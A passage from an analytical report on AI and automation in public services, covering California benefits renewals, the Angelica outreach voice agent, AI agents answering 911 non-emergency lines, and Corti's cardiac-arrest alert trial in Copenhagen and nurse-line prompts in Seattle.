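That is reasonable for a developmental disability but not for a pregnancy. Marquez pointed out that a record might still say a client is pregnant after the birth. If the exemption should have ended, the county may have overpaid her, and overpayments raise the state's error rate. Marquez also said the match had not yet reduced the counties' workload, because the guidance at the time still required workers to screen everyone who recertified from June onwards. He was asking for more staff when he said this, but the dates support his point about workload, since CalSAWS expected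 to load the new exemptions in mid-August, more than two months after the rules began.

Garcia said no one would lose benefits because of the delay, since July was the first month that could count against a person and October's benefits were the first anyone could lose. When asked who would check for people the match had missed, she said her department would compare the number of exemptions applied with the number it expected. That comparison should reveal a file that failed to load, but it would miss someone who appears in none of the files, like the cleaner with dizzy spells.

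Data will also go the other way, from CalFresh to Medi-Cal. From January, DHCS plans to treat anyone who is exempt from the CalFresh rules, or is meeting them, as satisfying the Medi-Cal rules too. If a CalFresh worker learns of the cleaner's illness at her interview and records an exemption, software can use that record to protect her Medi-Cal as well.

### A voice agent in Kern County

When software cannot renew a member, someone has to make sure the member knows about the renewal form. Kern Family Health Care, a Medi-Cal health plan in Bakersfield, has given much of that job to Angelica, a voice agent from the San Francisco start-up Careforce. The plan began using it in late 2025.

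CHCF's *How AI-Powered Outreach Is Helping Californians Keep Their Medi-Cal Coverage* reports that Angelica calls members three months before their coverage expires, two months earlier than the plan's staff used to. It explains the renewal in the member's language and asks whether their job or household has changed. It can answer questions about proof of income, and when it cannot help, it transfers the member to an employee or books an appointment.

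KFF Health News' *AI Is Being Used to Boost Medicaid Enrollment, but Not Without Concerns* describes Vanessa Barahona, an office cleaner who had received her renewal packet but not thought about it until an AI agent named Angelica called. Angelica spoke to her in Spanish, booked an appointment and rescheduled it when it conflicted with her work. Barahona renewed in time. The health plan introduced her to the reporter, so her experience may be better than average. In sample recordings, Angelica sometimes stopped abruptly when it and the other person spoke at once.

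The plan has spent about $370,000 on the software, which made more than 800,000 calls. It estimates that the same calls would have required 40 full-time employees and $2.4 million. That works out to about 46 cents a call with the software and $3 with staff. But the plan says no employee lost a job, and without the software it would probably have made fewer calls instead of hiring 40 people. Employees still have to keep the appointments that Angelica books.

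The effect on renewals is less clear than the cost. The plan reported a renewal rate of 94.9 percent for April 2026, while the whole state had renewed 65 percent of the members due in February, even after the extra three months. CHCF reports renewal rates of 38 percent before Careforce and 96 percent with it, but CHCF has invested $500,000 in the company. The 38 percent is probably the share of members who renewed automatically, which would leave out everyone who renewed with a form. Kern Family Health Care's *2026 Community Report* (2026) says that the automatic share fell from nearly 80 percent to less than 40 percent in Kern County by mid-2025.

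The plan also installed document scanners and began exchanging data with the county every day, texting members and following up with them in the 90 days after they lost coverage. The county stationed its own workers in the plan's building. Angelica may well have helped, but the published rates cannot separate its effect from the effects of these other changes. The plan could measure Angelica's effect by choosing at random which members Angelica calls first, much as Giannella and colleagues did with the interview line in Los Angeles.

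Such figures can easily mislead, as in Santa Clara County. Marquez told the April hearing that county staff had phoned people who had recently lost Medi-Cal and reached nearly 40 percent of them. Of those reached, 13 percent renewed by phone, compared with 7 percent of people who got only automated reminders. But those phone renewals were only about 5 percent of everyone called. If the 7 percent refers to everyone who got a reminder, the automated messages did slightly better, and at a much lower cost.

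Kern Family has a financial interest in keeping members enrolled because Medi-Cal pays the plan to cover them. That interest helps members who still qualify, and the main safeguard against keeping those who don't is that the county still decides eligibility. State rules also bar health plans from soliciting new members. Mark Duggan, a Stanford economist, told KFF Health News that insurers could use such tools to cherry-pick patients. A plan might, for instance, call healthy members more often than sick ones. There is no evidence that Kern Family does this, and it says it gives priority to members at the highest risk of losing coverage. But the county sees only the renewals that arrive, so it would not notice if the plan did favor healthy members.

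### Assistants for caseworkers

Language models could also help caseworkers. Code for America's *The Future of Government Services in an AI-Powered World* lists tasks such as sorting uploaded documents, extracting figures from pay stubs, summarising long case histories and rewriting notices in plain language. These are proposals from an organisation that builds such tools, and the paper gives no results for them.

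Nava, a company that builds government software, developed an open-source assistant that has been piloted in Los Angeles. It worked with Imagine LA, a non-profit whose benefits tool is used by caseworkers at community organisations. A caseworker types a question in ordinary language, and the assistant answers with quotations from official guidance and links to the source, so the caseworker can check the answer before passing it on. These caseworkers advise families and do not decide cases, so a wrong answer might discourage someone from applying but could not by itself end their benefits.

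The best-known accuracy tests appear in *AI-Powered Rules as Code*, a 2025 report from Georgetown University's Beeck Center. It found that some of ChatGPT's and Gemini's answers about SNAP and Medicaid rules were wrong or out of date, but that the answers improved when researchers supplied the official policy documents. The versions tested are now roughly two years old and much weaker than current models, so their mistakes are a poor guide to what a model would get wrong today.

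Supplying models with documents has probably remained more useful. A model that learned the CalFresh rules before July 2025 may answer that veterans are exempt from the work requirement, which used to be true. Greater intelligence will not correct this error unless the model looks up the current rule. Code for America recommends connecting models to a curated set of sources and regularly testing them on questions with known answers. Someone must then update both the sources and the answers whenever the law changes, and H.R. 1 changes it several times in three years.

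An assistant with a high score can also make errors in many cases. If it answers 95 percent of questions correctly and each case raises ten questions, about four cases in ten would include at least one wrong answer, assuming the errors are independent (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). Some of those errors would not change the outcome, so an agency would learn more from testing the assistant on whole cases than on separate questions.

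Six state agencies have committed to using AI for the Medicaid work requirements and 21 more are considering it, according to Stanford Health Policy's *AI Could Ease Looming Medicaid Work-Requirement Rollout* (2026). That piece summarises an article by Michelle Mello and Himaja Nagireddy, who recommend letting AI extract facts from documents such as pay stubs, approve clear cases and send uncertain ones to staff. They consider decisions about medical frailty riskier to automate, because someone has to judge whether a condition "significantly impairs" a person's ability to work.

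### Does it work to automate only approvals?

Mello and Nagireddy's advice resembles what the successful systems already do. Software renews or exempts people when the data support it, and staff deal with everyone else. This division makes sense because someone whom software wrongly refuses may go without medicine or food until the mistake is corrected, while someone it wrongly approves stays covered until the agency notices.

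In practice, though, most refusals happen without a person deciding to refuse. Of the 248,894 Californians who lost Medi-Cal at their February 2026 renewal, 87 percent lost it for procedural reasons. If the software doesn't approve a member, coverage ends unless the member or a worker acts. The 2023 renewal error, which cut off children together with their parents, began the same way. So a system that can only approve people can still do great harm if it approves too few.

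Wrong approvals can also cost money, because a CalFresh household may have to repay an overpayment and the state now faces penalties for errors in both CalFresh and Medi-Cal. Mello and Nagireddy expect that states using predictive tools will have to choose between wrongly removing eligible people and risking federal enforcement for keeping ineligible ones. A state that worries more about penalties than wrongful removals can tighten its data checks, and its software will then send forms to more people.

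The method also works less well for new applicants, who have no earlier case to compare with the wage data. In Georgetown CCF's *2025 Medicaid and CHIP Eligibility, Enrollment, and Renewal Policies Survey* (2025), 29 states said their systems completed more than half of automatic renewals without staff. But close to half of states could not decide new applications automatically within 24 hours, or did so for fewer than 10 percent of them.

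California could come closer to having only people refuse coverage if a worker reviewed every case before coverage lapsed over a missing form. Ten minutes per case would be enough to search other records but not to track down the member. At that rate, reviewing February's 217,510 procedural losses of coverage would have taken about 36,000 hours. If every month were like February, the state would need roughly 260 full-time workers for these reviews, about an eighth of the 2,000 that CWDA requested for Medi-Cal.

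## What 911 call takers do and which calls AI now answers

A 911 call taker may have only a minute or two to find out where the caller is and what is wrong. A county can restore someone's Medi-Cal weeks after wrongly ending it, but the time lost when an ambulance goes to the wrong street can't be recovered. Dispatch centres have therefore kept people on almost all 911 calls. They use AI voice agents mainly on their non-emergency lines, which people ring about noisy neighbours, towed cars and break-ins discovered the next morning.

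### What a call taker has to judge

The San Diego County Sheriff's Office's *Phone Dispatcher Procedure Manual* (2021) begins by describing what call takers weigh when the rules leave them a choice: the circumstances, the available resources, the law and their training. Many of the more specific rules also depend on what a call taker hears or infers.

San Diego's call takers locate a mobile call by the latitude and longitude on their screen unless they can get something more accurate. If a driver crashes at night and does not know the name of the road, the estimated location might cover a motorway, its slip road and a street underneath. The call taker can ask which way the driver was heading, what was on the last sign, and whether traffic is passing above or below. A frightened caller may also give their home address out of habit, and the call taker has to notice that it is ten miles from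 the phone.

Some callers cannot speak, and whether anyone checks on them can depend on how one call taker interprets a muffled noise. When nobody responds on a mobile call, the call taker listens for a while. If the call taker hears sounds of distress, they create an incident for officers to attend. Otherwise, they disconnect and only record the call.

Other callers disguise what they are saying. In 2019 a woman in Oregon, Ohio, called 911 and asked for a pizza because the man attacking her mother could hear the call. The dispatcher, Tim Teneyck, first told her she had the wrong number. When she insisted that he didn't understand, he realised what she was doing, asked questions she could safely answer, and told officers to turn off their sirens before they arrived. The pizza call is now so well known that a current language model would probably recognise it, but a disguise that the caller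 invents on the spot is harder for both software and people to recognise.

The call taker has to recognise a cardiac arrest by phone before coaching someone through resuscitation. Patients often gasp for the first few minutes, so a relative may say the patient is still breathing. In a 2013 study of recorded calls in King County, Washington, Lewis, Stubbs and Eisenberg found that dispatchers recognised 80 percent of cardiac arrests. The figure was 92 percent when the dispatcher established whether the patient was conscious and breathing normally.

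Training can help call takers get more callers to perform chest compressions. In 2016 Bentley Bobrow and colleagues compared cardiac arrests in Arizona before and after 911 centres adopted new guidelines, trained their staff and gave them feedback on recorded calls. The share of patients who received chest compressions under phone instruction rose from 44 to 53 percent, and survival rose from 9.1 to 12 percent. Other care may have improved over the same period, so the programme may not account for all of the gains.

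A script stops call takers from forgetting vital questions, but following it too rigidly can be dangerous. In Dallas in 1984, a man asked for an ambulance for his stepmother, who was having trouble breathing. The nurse who screened the fire department's calls kept asking to speak to the patient. He said she was incoherent, he swore, and they argued about his language. His stepmother died before help arrived. In the account of the sociologists Jack Whalen, Don Zimmerman and Marilyn Whalen, who analysed the recording in 1988, the caller believed he had already made his request, while the nurse was still deciding whether he qualified for an ambulance.

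The nurse should have dropped the question, because a patient being too incoherent to talk is reason enough to send help. A voice agent would have had the advantage of not taking offence at the swearing, but it would still have needed to treat the failure to answer as evidence about the patient.

### Too few people to answer

Centres adopt AI largely because they cannot fill these jobs. Built In's *What the Future of Human-AI Collaboration Looks Like for Emergency Response* cites a survey of 1,379 employees of 911 centres in which 74 percent reported open positions and 58 percent reported difficulty in hiring. *Third Annual "Pulse of 9-1-1" Report Now Available* (2025), from NENA, the professional association for 911 staff, reports that burnout had overtaken staff shortages as the main concern. NENA ran that survey with Carbyne, which sells software to 911 centres. Two years earlier, 82 percent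 of centres in the same survey series had reported being understaffed, according to the U.S. Fire Administration's *New Survey of Emergency Communications Center Personnel Offers Insight* (2023).

These percentages count workplaces with any shortage, so they don't show how many jobs are vacant. Milwaukee Magazine's *Waukesha County is Leading Wisconsin* cites a 2023 industry survey in which more than a third of centres had over 30 percent of their jobs vacant. The San Diego sheriff had 17 vacancies among 115 dispatcher jobs, or 15 percent, in March 2026. In 2009 APCO, another professional association, put national turnover at about 19 percent a year, which is still the figure usually cited.

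The same staff answer the non-emergency line, which is often busier than 911. In Kane's *Use of AI for Non-Emergency Call Diversion in PSAPs*, the operations manager of the centre in Arlington County, Virginia, reports 264,414 administrative calls in 2022 and 78,552 calls to 911. Staff logged 24,097 calls about fire alarms and 19,318 about towed or repossessed cars, compared with 839 cardiac arrests and 320 building fires. Many of the alarm calls came from owners giving the required notice that an alarm was out of service. The alarm and towing calls took up three hours of every shift.

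In San Diego, call takers must put a routine caller on hold if a 911 call is waiting. Under such a rule, a staff shortage affects non-emergency callers first. Norcross (2026) reported in *Have a non-emergency?* that the Willamette Valley centre in Oregon takes about 500,000 calls a year for 32 agencies, and that non-emergency callers there have waited up to 25 minutes.

### How a voice agent handles a call

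Arlington introduced its first system in 2023. For about 30 days, software answered the non-emergency line, asked callers why they were ringing and recorded their answers. The centre then grouped phrases with the same meaning, such as "my car is gone" and "I think I've been towed", and linked each group to a response.

When someone calls, the software turns their speech into text, compares it with these groups and, if it finds a match, asks the caller to confirm the subject. Callers who confirm can receive a texted link to the right web page, after which the call ends. Anyone who says no or opts out later joins the queue for a call taker. Arlington first relied on the system during a violent windstorm, when many people called to report fallen trees and power cuts.

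Newer AI agents can hold a conversation. In Clark County, Washington, callers describe the problem in their own words, according to *Meet AVA*, a guide from the county's 911 agency, CRESA. If a case needs a person, the agent passes on the details it has gathered so the caller doesn't have to start again.

When someone calls to report a bicycle stolen overnight, the AI agent transcribes the call, classifies it as a past theft, asks for the address, the time and a description, and then files a report. In Akron, Ohio, staff review the details before officers respond, according to *Ohio Police Department Lets AI Answer Non-Emergency Calls* (2025). If a caller wants to pay a parking ticket, the agent in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, asks which town issued it and routes the call there, according to Gov1's *Wis. counties turn to AI to manage non-emergency police calls*.

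If someone reporting a stolen bicycle adds that the thief is still in the garage, the AI agent should transfer the call to a person at once. In La Crosse, certain keywords trigger a transfer, and callers can ask for a person at any point. PenCom, a 911 centre in Washington state, also transfers calls to a person when the caller mentions domestic violence or sexual assault, according to the Peninsula Daily News' *911 call center making changes*.

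Akron, La Crosse and PenCom all use Ava, an AI agent from the Seattle start-up Aurelian. Each centre sets its own rules for transferring calls, but a fault in the underlying software could affect many centres at once, just as one coding error affects every benefits case with the same feature.

### What centres report

Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reported in December that 42 percent of 911 centres were using, testing or evaluating AI. The 740 professionals surveyed thought AI should start with routine tasks such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls, and broadly agreed that it would never replace human staff. The 42 percent includes centres that are only considering a purchase, so the share with a voice agent answering live calls may be much smaller. New agents are still appearing, and Salt Lake County scheduled one to launch on its non-emergency line on 4 December, according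 to KSL's *AI agent coming to Salt Lake County non-emergency line*.

Lake County, Indiana, near Chicago, began using an AI agent for non-emergency calls because of a severe staff shortage. The agent handled more than 35,000 calls within months, according to CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls* (2026). The centre answers more than 670,000 calls a year, according to Lake County Emergency Communications. If the 35,000 calls came over six months, the agent took about one call in ten.

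Figueroa (2026) reported in *Calif. sheriff's department to answer non-emergency calls with AI* that the San Diego County sheriff's office gets nearly 400,000 non-emergency calls and more than 300,000 calls to 911 a year. In its first week, the AI agent diverted almost 20 percent of the non-emergency calls from dispatchers. At that rate, it would divert about 80,000 calls a year at a running cost of $150,000, or just under $2 per diverted call.

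On one Tuesday soon after the launch, non-emergency callers who needed a dispatcher waited an average of 128 seconds, compared with 211 seconds on the same day a year earlier. Two days are too few to show that the agent caused the difference. The 128 seconds may also leave out the time callers first spent with the agent. If that took a minute, the total wait fell only to 188 seconds.

Motorola Solutions' *How SDSO is using AI to deflect 71% of non-emergency calls* gives a much higher rate for San Diego. Motorola presents the agent as its own product, although Figueroa named a start-up called Hyper as the supplier. The sheriff's office kept adding types of call that the agent could complete, which would raise the rate. But the agent also sends some calls to a new team of ten people who answer the non-emergency line from home, and the 71 percent may count those calls as deflected even though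 people answer them.

Other centres' figures are just as hard to compare.

| Centre | Share of calls | What the share describes |
|---|---|---|
| Monterey County, California | 30 percent (2,920 of 9,635) | Calls completed without a call taker in April 2024 |
| San Diego sheriff, first week | Almost 20 percent | Non-emergency calls diverted from 911 dispatchers |
| San Diego sheriff, later | 71 percent | "Deflected" calls, according to the vendor |
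| PenCom, Washington | About 60 percent | Forecast from testing |
| Volusia County, Florida | 98.5 percent | Non-emergency reports "successfully resolved" |

The Monterey figure comes from NTIA's *Improving 911 Operations with Artificial Intelligence*, where the centre's director calls it a 30 percent improvement in efficiency. But it is a share of calls, and the time saved would be smaller if those were the shortest ones. The Volusia figure comes from FOX 35 Orlando's *Volusia County using AI to help with non-emergency calls*, which drew on information from the sheriff's office and Aurelian. That figure doesn't show how often the agent missed an emergency, because a call can look resolved when the agent has misunderstood it.

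Arlington counted 22,167 fewer administrative calls in the first half of 2024 than in the first half of 2022, a fall of about 17 percent if calls in 2022 came evenly through the year. But the county had also hired a company to take tow notifications, which had produced 19,318 calls in 2022. That change could explain over 9,600 of the reduction. The agent and other factors would account for the remaining 12,500 or so.

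Most of these centres say they are not cutting jobs. Brown County, Wisconsin, which handled about 160,000 non-emergency calls in 2025, said its agent would not affect staffing levels (WTAQ, *Brown County Public Safety Communications Launches AVA Virtual Assistant for Non-Emergency Calls*, 2026). Police1 reported that Volusia County moved several dispatchers from routine calls to emergencies and cut overtime. But an agent can eliminate a vacant job. Milligan (2025), in *Central Dispatch Eyes Using AI for Non-Emergency Calls*, described a proposal in Grand Traverse County, Michigan, as the first time AI could replace a county staff position. In San Diego, the ten people working from home will fill ten of the 17 vacancies, with shorter training and lower pay than 911 dispatchers.

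### New Orleans and the wrong headline

New Orleans is unusual because its AI agent answers some 911 calls. Many people may call about the same car crash, which can delay someone with a different emergency, so the agent screens these duplicate calls. It answers only if every call taker is busy and the call comes from within 200 metres of a crash that someone has already reported, according to *No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI* (2026), a statement from OPCD, the agency that runs the centre.

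The agent asks whether the caller is calling about that crash. Any answer other than yes, in any language, returns the caller to the queue for a person. If the caller says yes, the agent tells them that the centre already knows about the crash, and that they should stay on the line if they were involved or have more information but may otherwise hang up. The centre has used the agent since autumn 2023 and says its compliance team has audited it heavily, but the statement includes no error rate.

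In summer 2026, the Shreveport Times wrongly reported in a headline that AI would replace the people who answer New Orleans' 911 calls. The city's 911 agency had not replaced its call takers, and Tyler explained in the article itself, *New Orleans will use AI to answer 911 calls* (2026), that the AI would only direct emergencies to a human dispatcher. The New York Post, Fox and Newsweek ran similar versions, according to Axios' *No, AI isn't answering all of New Orleans' 911 calls* (2026). The Shreveport Times changed its headline on 10 August and apologised soon afterwards, according to OPCD's *Shreveport Times apologizes for incorrect story on AI & New Orleans 911* (2026).

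Karl Fasold, the agency's director, told Axios that he would readily use AI on the city's non-emergency line because "if it messes up, it's not a tragedy, it's an inconvenience." He said a mistake on 911 could kill someone. That distinction is sensible but relies on callers choosing the right number.

### How voice agents can fail

Callers sometimes report emergencies on the non-emergency line. In Volusia County, someone who rang about a minor car accident mentioned chest pains, and Ava transferred the call to 911. Reporters who made a test call about chest pain in Waukesha County, Wisconsin, also reached a dispatcher, according to CBS 58's *Waukesha County dispatch center to use AI to answer non-emergency calls*. Both examples are encouraging, but chest pain is among the easiest emergencies to recognise. A caller who says her husband is "talking funny" and has dropped his cup may be describing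 a stroke without using any obvious keyword.

San Diego documented a classification error in the keyword system it used before the current AI agent. According to Motorola, which had an interest in making the old system look bad, the software classified "fireworks" as "fire". That error would waste a dispatcher's time but would not leave an emergency unanswered. The current agent processes the caller's whole statement, which should help it classify calls about both fireworks and strokes.

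The New Orleans system could mistake a second crash for the first, although the agency has not described a case of this. A circle with a radius of 200 metres covers nearly 13 hectares, enough to include both sides of a motorway and the streets beside it. A driver who passes a second crash 150 metres from the first might say yes when the agent asks about "the accident", hear that help is coming and hang up. The instruction to stay on the line is a better safeguard when the caller was in the second crash than when the caller only saw it.

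Call takers can make the same mistake, since San Diego's manual also requires them to combine reports of the same incident. But they can check by asking what colour the cars are. The agent could ask too, which would make the call slightly longer.

A location error can make this worse. If the phone's estimated position is 150 metres off, a caller 300 metres from a known crash may appear to be inside the circle. On non-emergency lines, the agent also has to choose the right agency. Many people who ring the San Diego sheriff need the city police, so the sheriff's office taught the agent local names such as "IB" for Imperial Beach. An agent that misheard the neighbourhood could send the caller to the wrong agency, though this has not been documented in San Diego.

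In 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested speech recognition systems from five large technology companies, which got about 35 percent of words wrong for Black speakers and 19 percent for white speakers. Current systems are much better, so those rates no longer apply, but they show why a centre should test its agent with local accents and background noise. According to FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026), a 2019 memo in Seattle warned of bias by accent, disability and race before the city's fire department began using AI to advise its dispatchers. Tyler's corrected article, *New Orleans hoping limited AI use could speed response for emergencies* (2026), mentions trouble with accents as a possibility but gives no case of it there.

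The New Orleans agent transfers callers to a person when an answer is unclear, which limits the harm from mishearing. Agents may also help people who speak little English. San Diego's agent understands several languages, while call takers there bring in a translator when needed.

Jeff Hebert, who coordinates communications for the San Diego sheriff, acknowledged that a few callers became frustrated with talking to a machine. They can ask for a dispatcher but then have to wait in the queue. If they hang up instead, a centre that treats every call that never reached a dispatcher as a success will count theirs as one. Social Security's phone statistics similarly could not separate satisfied callers from those who gave up.

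TechSpot's *A misleading headline made people think AI was replacing 911 dispatchers* (2026) reported that, after the New Orleans headline, one person worried online about a caller who asks for a pizza and reaches AI. The New Orleans agent would return that caller to the queue because the caller had not answered "yes". The fear is more realistic for non-emergency lines, where an agent might decide that the caller had rung the wrong number, as Teneyck first did.

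### Missed emergencies and unanswered calls

The number of emergencies that an agent misdirects depends on three things:

misdirected emergencies = calls × share that are emergencies × share of emergencies missed

Suppose an AI agent answers 80,000 calls a year to a non-emergency line, and 1 percent of them, or 800, are really emergencies. If the agent misses 2 percent of those emergencies, it misdirects 16 calls a year. If it misses 10 percent, it misdirects 80. The rates are invented, but the centre in Lompoc, California, handles about 80,000 calls of all kinds a year, often with only two dispatchers on duty, KSBY reported.

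Without the agent, the same 800 callers would wait for a person. If 5 percent hung up before anyone answered, 40 emergencies would go unheard, more than the 16 the agent would miss. The agent would also get the other 784 callers to a dispatcher sooner, as long as its transfers go ahead of routine calls.

The 16 callers whose emergencies the agent files as routine reports could still be worse off than the 40 who give up on hold. They may wait, believing that help is on the way, while callers who give up know that nobody has heard them and can dial 911.

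A centre can miss fewer emergencies by having the agent transfer any call with a hint of danger. Suppose this sends 10 percent of the 79,200 routine calls to a dispatcher unnecessarily. That is 7,920 calls, or about ten for every real emergency, but the agent still keeps 90 percent of routine calls away from staff. Centres can therefore use a very cautious agent on this line, because emergencies are so rare.

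The remaining misses are hard to find for the same reason. A supervisor who checked 1,000 calls at random would find 0.2 of the 16 on average, and so would usually find none. It would be more efficient to start with the recordings of people who called 911 within an hour of speaking to the agent.

The agent would help less with emergencies that arrive on 911. Where call takers already put routine callers on hold to answer 911, removing the routine calls saves them an interruption but doesn't add staff, so a centre with two dispatchers would still have only two when three people ring 911 at once. If an agent completed 60 percent of the 80,000 calls and each would have taken three minutes, it would save 2,400 hours a year, or the time of about 1.4 full-time workers. Keeping one more dispatcher on duty around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year, or about five workers.

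## AI that listens to 911 calls and advises dispatchers

Some software only listens while a person handles the call and shows that person advice on screen, unlike voice agents, which talk to callers themselves. Researchers in Copenhagen tested whether such software could help recognise more cardiac arrests. Seattle's fire department uses this kind of software to identify medical callers who might not need an ambulance right away. In both cities, the staff who question medical callers are called dispatchers.

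### From speech to an alert

The Danish company Corti developed the software used in both cities. In the Copenhagen version, one model turned the audio into text and a second used the text to predict whether the patient was in cardiac arrest, according to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*. The software recalculated the probability every second from everything said so far, according to Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues' *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (2021). Once the probability passed a preset threshold, the software displayed a conspicuous alert on the dispatcher's main screen without giving reasons.

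Suppose a man says that his father has collapsed and is snoring, and the software estimates a 10 percent chance of cardiac arrest. The dispatcher asks whether the father is breathing normally. The son says "only now and then", and the estimate rises to 60 percent. The new estimate depended on the dispatcher's question, so the software works less well if the dispatcher asks the wrong things.

Two measures describe how good the alerts are:

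sensitivity = real cases flagged ÷ all real cases

positive predictive value = real cases flagged ÷ all calls flagged

The table shows how both change with the threshold, using invented figures for 10,000 calls that include 100 cardiac arrests.

| Threshold | Arrests flagged | Arrests missed | False alarms | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60 | 40 | 40 | 60% | 60% |
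| Medium | 85 | 15 | 300 | 85% | 22% |
| Low | 95 | 5 | 905 | 95% | 9.5% |

At the medium threshold, the software wrongly flags only 3 percent of the 9,900 calls that don't involve cardiac arrest, but most of its alerts are false because cardiac arrests are rare.

The best threshold depends on what a correct alert gains and what a false one costs. If *p* is the chance that an alert is right, acting on it makes sense when:

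*p* > cost of a false alarm ÷ (gain from a correct alert + cost of a false alarm)

If finding one more cardiac arrest is worth 20 unnecessary ambulance trips, lowering the threshold is worthwhile when *p*, the share of added alerts that are real, exceeds 1 ÷ 21, or about 5 percent. Moving from the high threshold to the medium one is worthwhile, because 25 of the 285 added alerts (9 percent) are real. Moving from medium to low is not, because only 10 of the 615 added alerts (1.6 percent) are real.

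### Software against dispatchers in Copenhagen

Blomberg, Folke and colleagues (2019) ran the software on recordings of 108,607 emergency calls from 2014, 918 of them about cardiac arrests, and compared its results with what the dispatchers had recognised at the time (*Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest*). The later trial repeated this comparison on 169,049 live calls between September 2018 and December 2019, including 1,110 about cardiac arrests.

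| | Dispatchers, recorded calls | Software, recorded calls | Dispatchers, live calls | Software, live calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 72.5% | 84.1% | 77.5% | 85.0% |
| Positive predictive value | 33.0% | 20.9% | 55.8% | 17.8% |
| Other calls wrongly flagged | 1.2% | 2.7% | 0.4% | 2.6% |

The software was also faster on the recordings, recognising a cardiac arrest in a median of 44 seconds, compared with 54 for the dispatchers. On the live calls, these percentages mean that the software missed about 167 arrests and the dispatchers missed 250. But the software raised roughly 4,400 false alarms, and the dispatchers raised about 700.

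The software's accuracy barely changed between the laboratory and daily use, although medical software often does worse in daily use. However, it processed only three quarters of the calls received during the trial because its servers were too small.

How much such software could help depends on how well a centre's staff already perform. *The accuracy of medical dispatch*, a 2018 review, reports that the share of cardiac arrests identified by dispatchers ranged from 66 percent in one service to 93 percent in another that had changed its protocol. Copenhagen's dispatchers are nurses and paramedics, so a centre whose staff have less medical training might benefit more.

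### The trial of the alerts

Better software helps a patient only if the dispatcher acts on it, so Blomberg and colleagues randomized whether dispatchers saw an alert each time the software detected a possible cardiac arrest. Dispatchers could ignore an alert, but if they accepted it, their instructions were to send an ambulance and a doctor's vehicle immediately.

The researchers then removed false alarms, repeat calls about the same patient, and calls in which someone had started resuscitation before ringing. That left 654 confirmed cardiac arrests. Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 (93.1 percent) when they saw the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5 percent) when they did not, a difference that was not statistically significant (P = 0.15). Recognition took about 1.7 minutes in both groups. Dispatchers began resuscitation instructions in 65 percent of calls with alerts and 62 percent without, which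 was not a significant difference either.

The researchers' main explanation is that dispatchers did not follow the alerts. In 22 calls, the dispatcher never recognised the cardiac arrest despite a correct alert on the screen. Dispatchers who saw an alert and did recognise the arrest took an average of 20 seconds after it appeared, while those in the comparison group took 22 seconds from when the hidden alert would have appeared. So most dispatchers seem to have relied on their own judgement and taken their usual time.

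The software flagged 2,581 calls in the group that saw alerts, or about five a day across the whole centre, and 82 percent were false alarms. A dispatcher who had checked several false alarms would reasonably doubt the next alert, especially as it came without an explanation. Blomberg and colleagues wrote that they should have trained the dispatchers more. They also suggested that dispatchers may have learned from earlier alerts and done better on calls without one, which would have narrowed the gap between the groups.

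The trial included only cardiac arrests that the software had flagged, which also limited how much the alerts could achieve. Dispatchers recognised 90.5 percent of those arrests without help, compared with 77.5 percent of all arrests. The exclusions may account for part of that difference, but the difference suggests that the software mostly detected the same arrests as the dispatchers. If dispatchers in both groups had seen and followed every alert, they would have recognised 54 more arrests: the 22 already mentioned and 32 in the comparison group.

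The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. The researchers had planned for a 10-point difference, which would have required dispatchers to follow almost every alert. A rough calculation from the published counts puts the true effect between a loss of 2 points and a gain of 7. The result is good evidence against a large benefit from these alerts, used in this way, but not against a small one.

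If dispatchers had acted on every alert, they would have sent out 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7 percent, or about 28 for each additional cardiac arrest recognised. That may be worthwhile for a service with spare ambulances. Dispatchers would also have recognised other arrests about 20 seconds sooner.

### Later studies

Since the trial, researchers have mostly tested software on recorded calls. Fredrik Byrsell and colleagues studied 851 cardiac arrest calls in Sweden. The software's vendor, Corti, carries the paper's abstract on its website under the title *Machine learning can support dispatchers*. Within the first minute, the software recognised 36 percent of the arrests and the dispatchers recognised 25 percent. By the end of the call, the figures were 86 and 84 percent. The software was faster at settings that allowed more false alarms.

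In 2023 Jonathan Wenstrup and colleagues tested software for recognising strokes on calls to a medical helpline in Copenhagen. It found 63 percent of strokes, while call takers had found 53 percent. Its alerts were also correct more often, 25 percent of the time compared with 17 percent for call takers. With cardiac arrest, software had found more patients but a lower share of its alerts were correct. Strokes are harder to recognise by phone than cardiac arrests, so there was more room for improvement.

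Neither study tested whether dispatchers would act on the advice. Reviews that start from these comparisons can make the evidence look stronger than it is. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* (November 2025), for example, uses the 108,607 Copenhagen recordings to illustrate the "clear potential" of such software.

The software in the Copenhagen trial is now about eight years old, and speech recognition has improved greatly since. If a current model flagged 95 percent of the 1,110 cardiac arrests and wrongly flagged 0.5 percent of the other calls, it would raise about 840 false alarms instead of 4,400. About 56 percent of its alerts would be right, the same share as the dispatchers' own judgements, and it would miss only about 55 arrests, compared with the dispatchers' 250. Dispatchers would have much better grounds for trusting such alerts, but only another trial could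 show whether they would trust them.

### Seattle's prompts to use a nurse line

Seattle applied Corti's software to less serious calls. Its fire department had begun transferring some 911 callers in February 2022 to a nurse line in Texas, run by the city's ambulance contractor, American Medical Response (AMR). Seattle Fire Department (2022) announced that dispatchers would be able to transfer 8,000 to 10,000 calls a year. The nurses can give advice, arrange a virtual appointment, send the caller to a clinic by Uber, or order an ambulance.

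The department had signed a data-sharing agreement with Corti in 2019. At first it used the AI only to check finished calls, according to Seattle Times reporter Beekman (2026) in *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls*. Staff can review only a small share of calls, and the software could check many more to see whether dispatchers had asked the right questions. Boston's ambulance service has used it for the same purpose.

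In December 2023 Seattle turned on live prompts in the software that listens to its 911 medical calls. When a call seems suitable for the nurse line, the software messages the dispatcher to suggest a transfer. It listens to every medical call, and the department says it does not penalise dispatchers who ignore the message.

In a 2024 Corti news release, Michael Sayre, the department's medical director, credited the software with a 50 percent increase in calls sent to the nurse line. A department spokesperson told Beekman in May 2026 that the increase was actually 32 percent.

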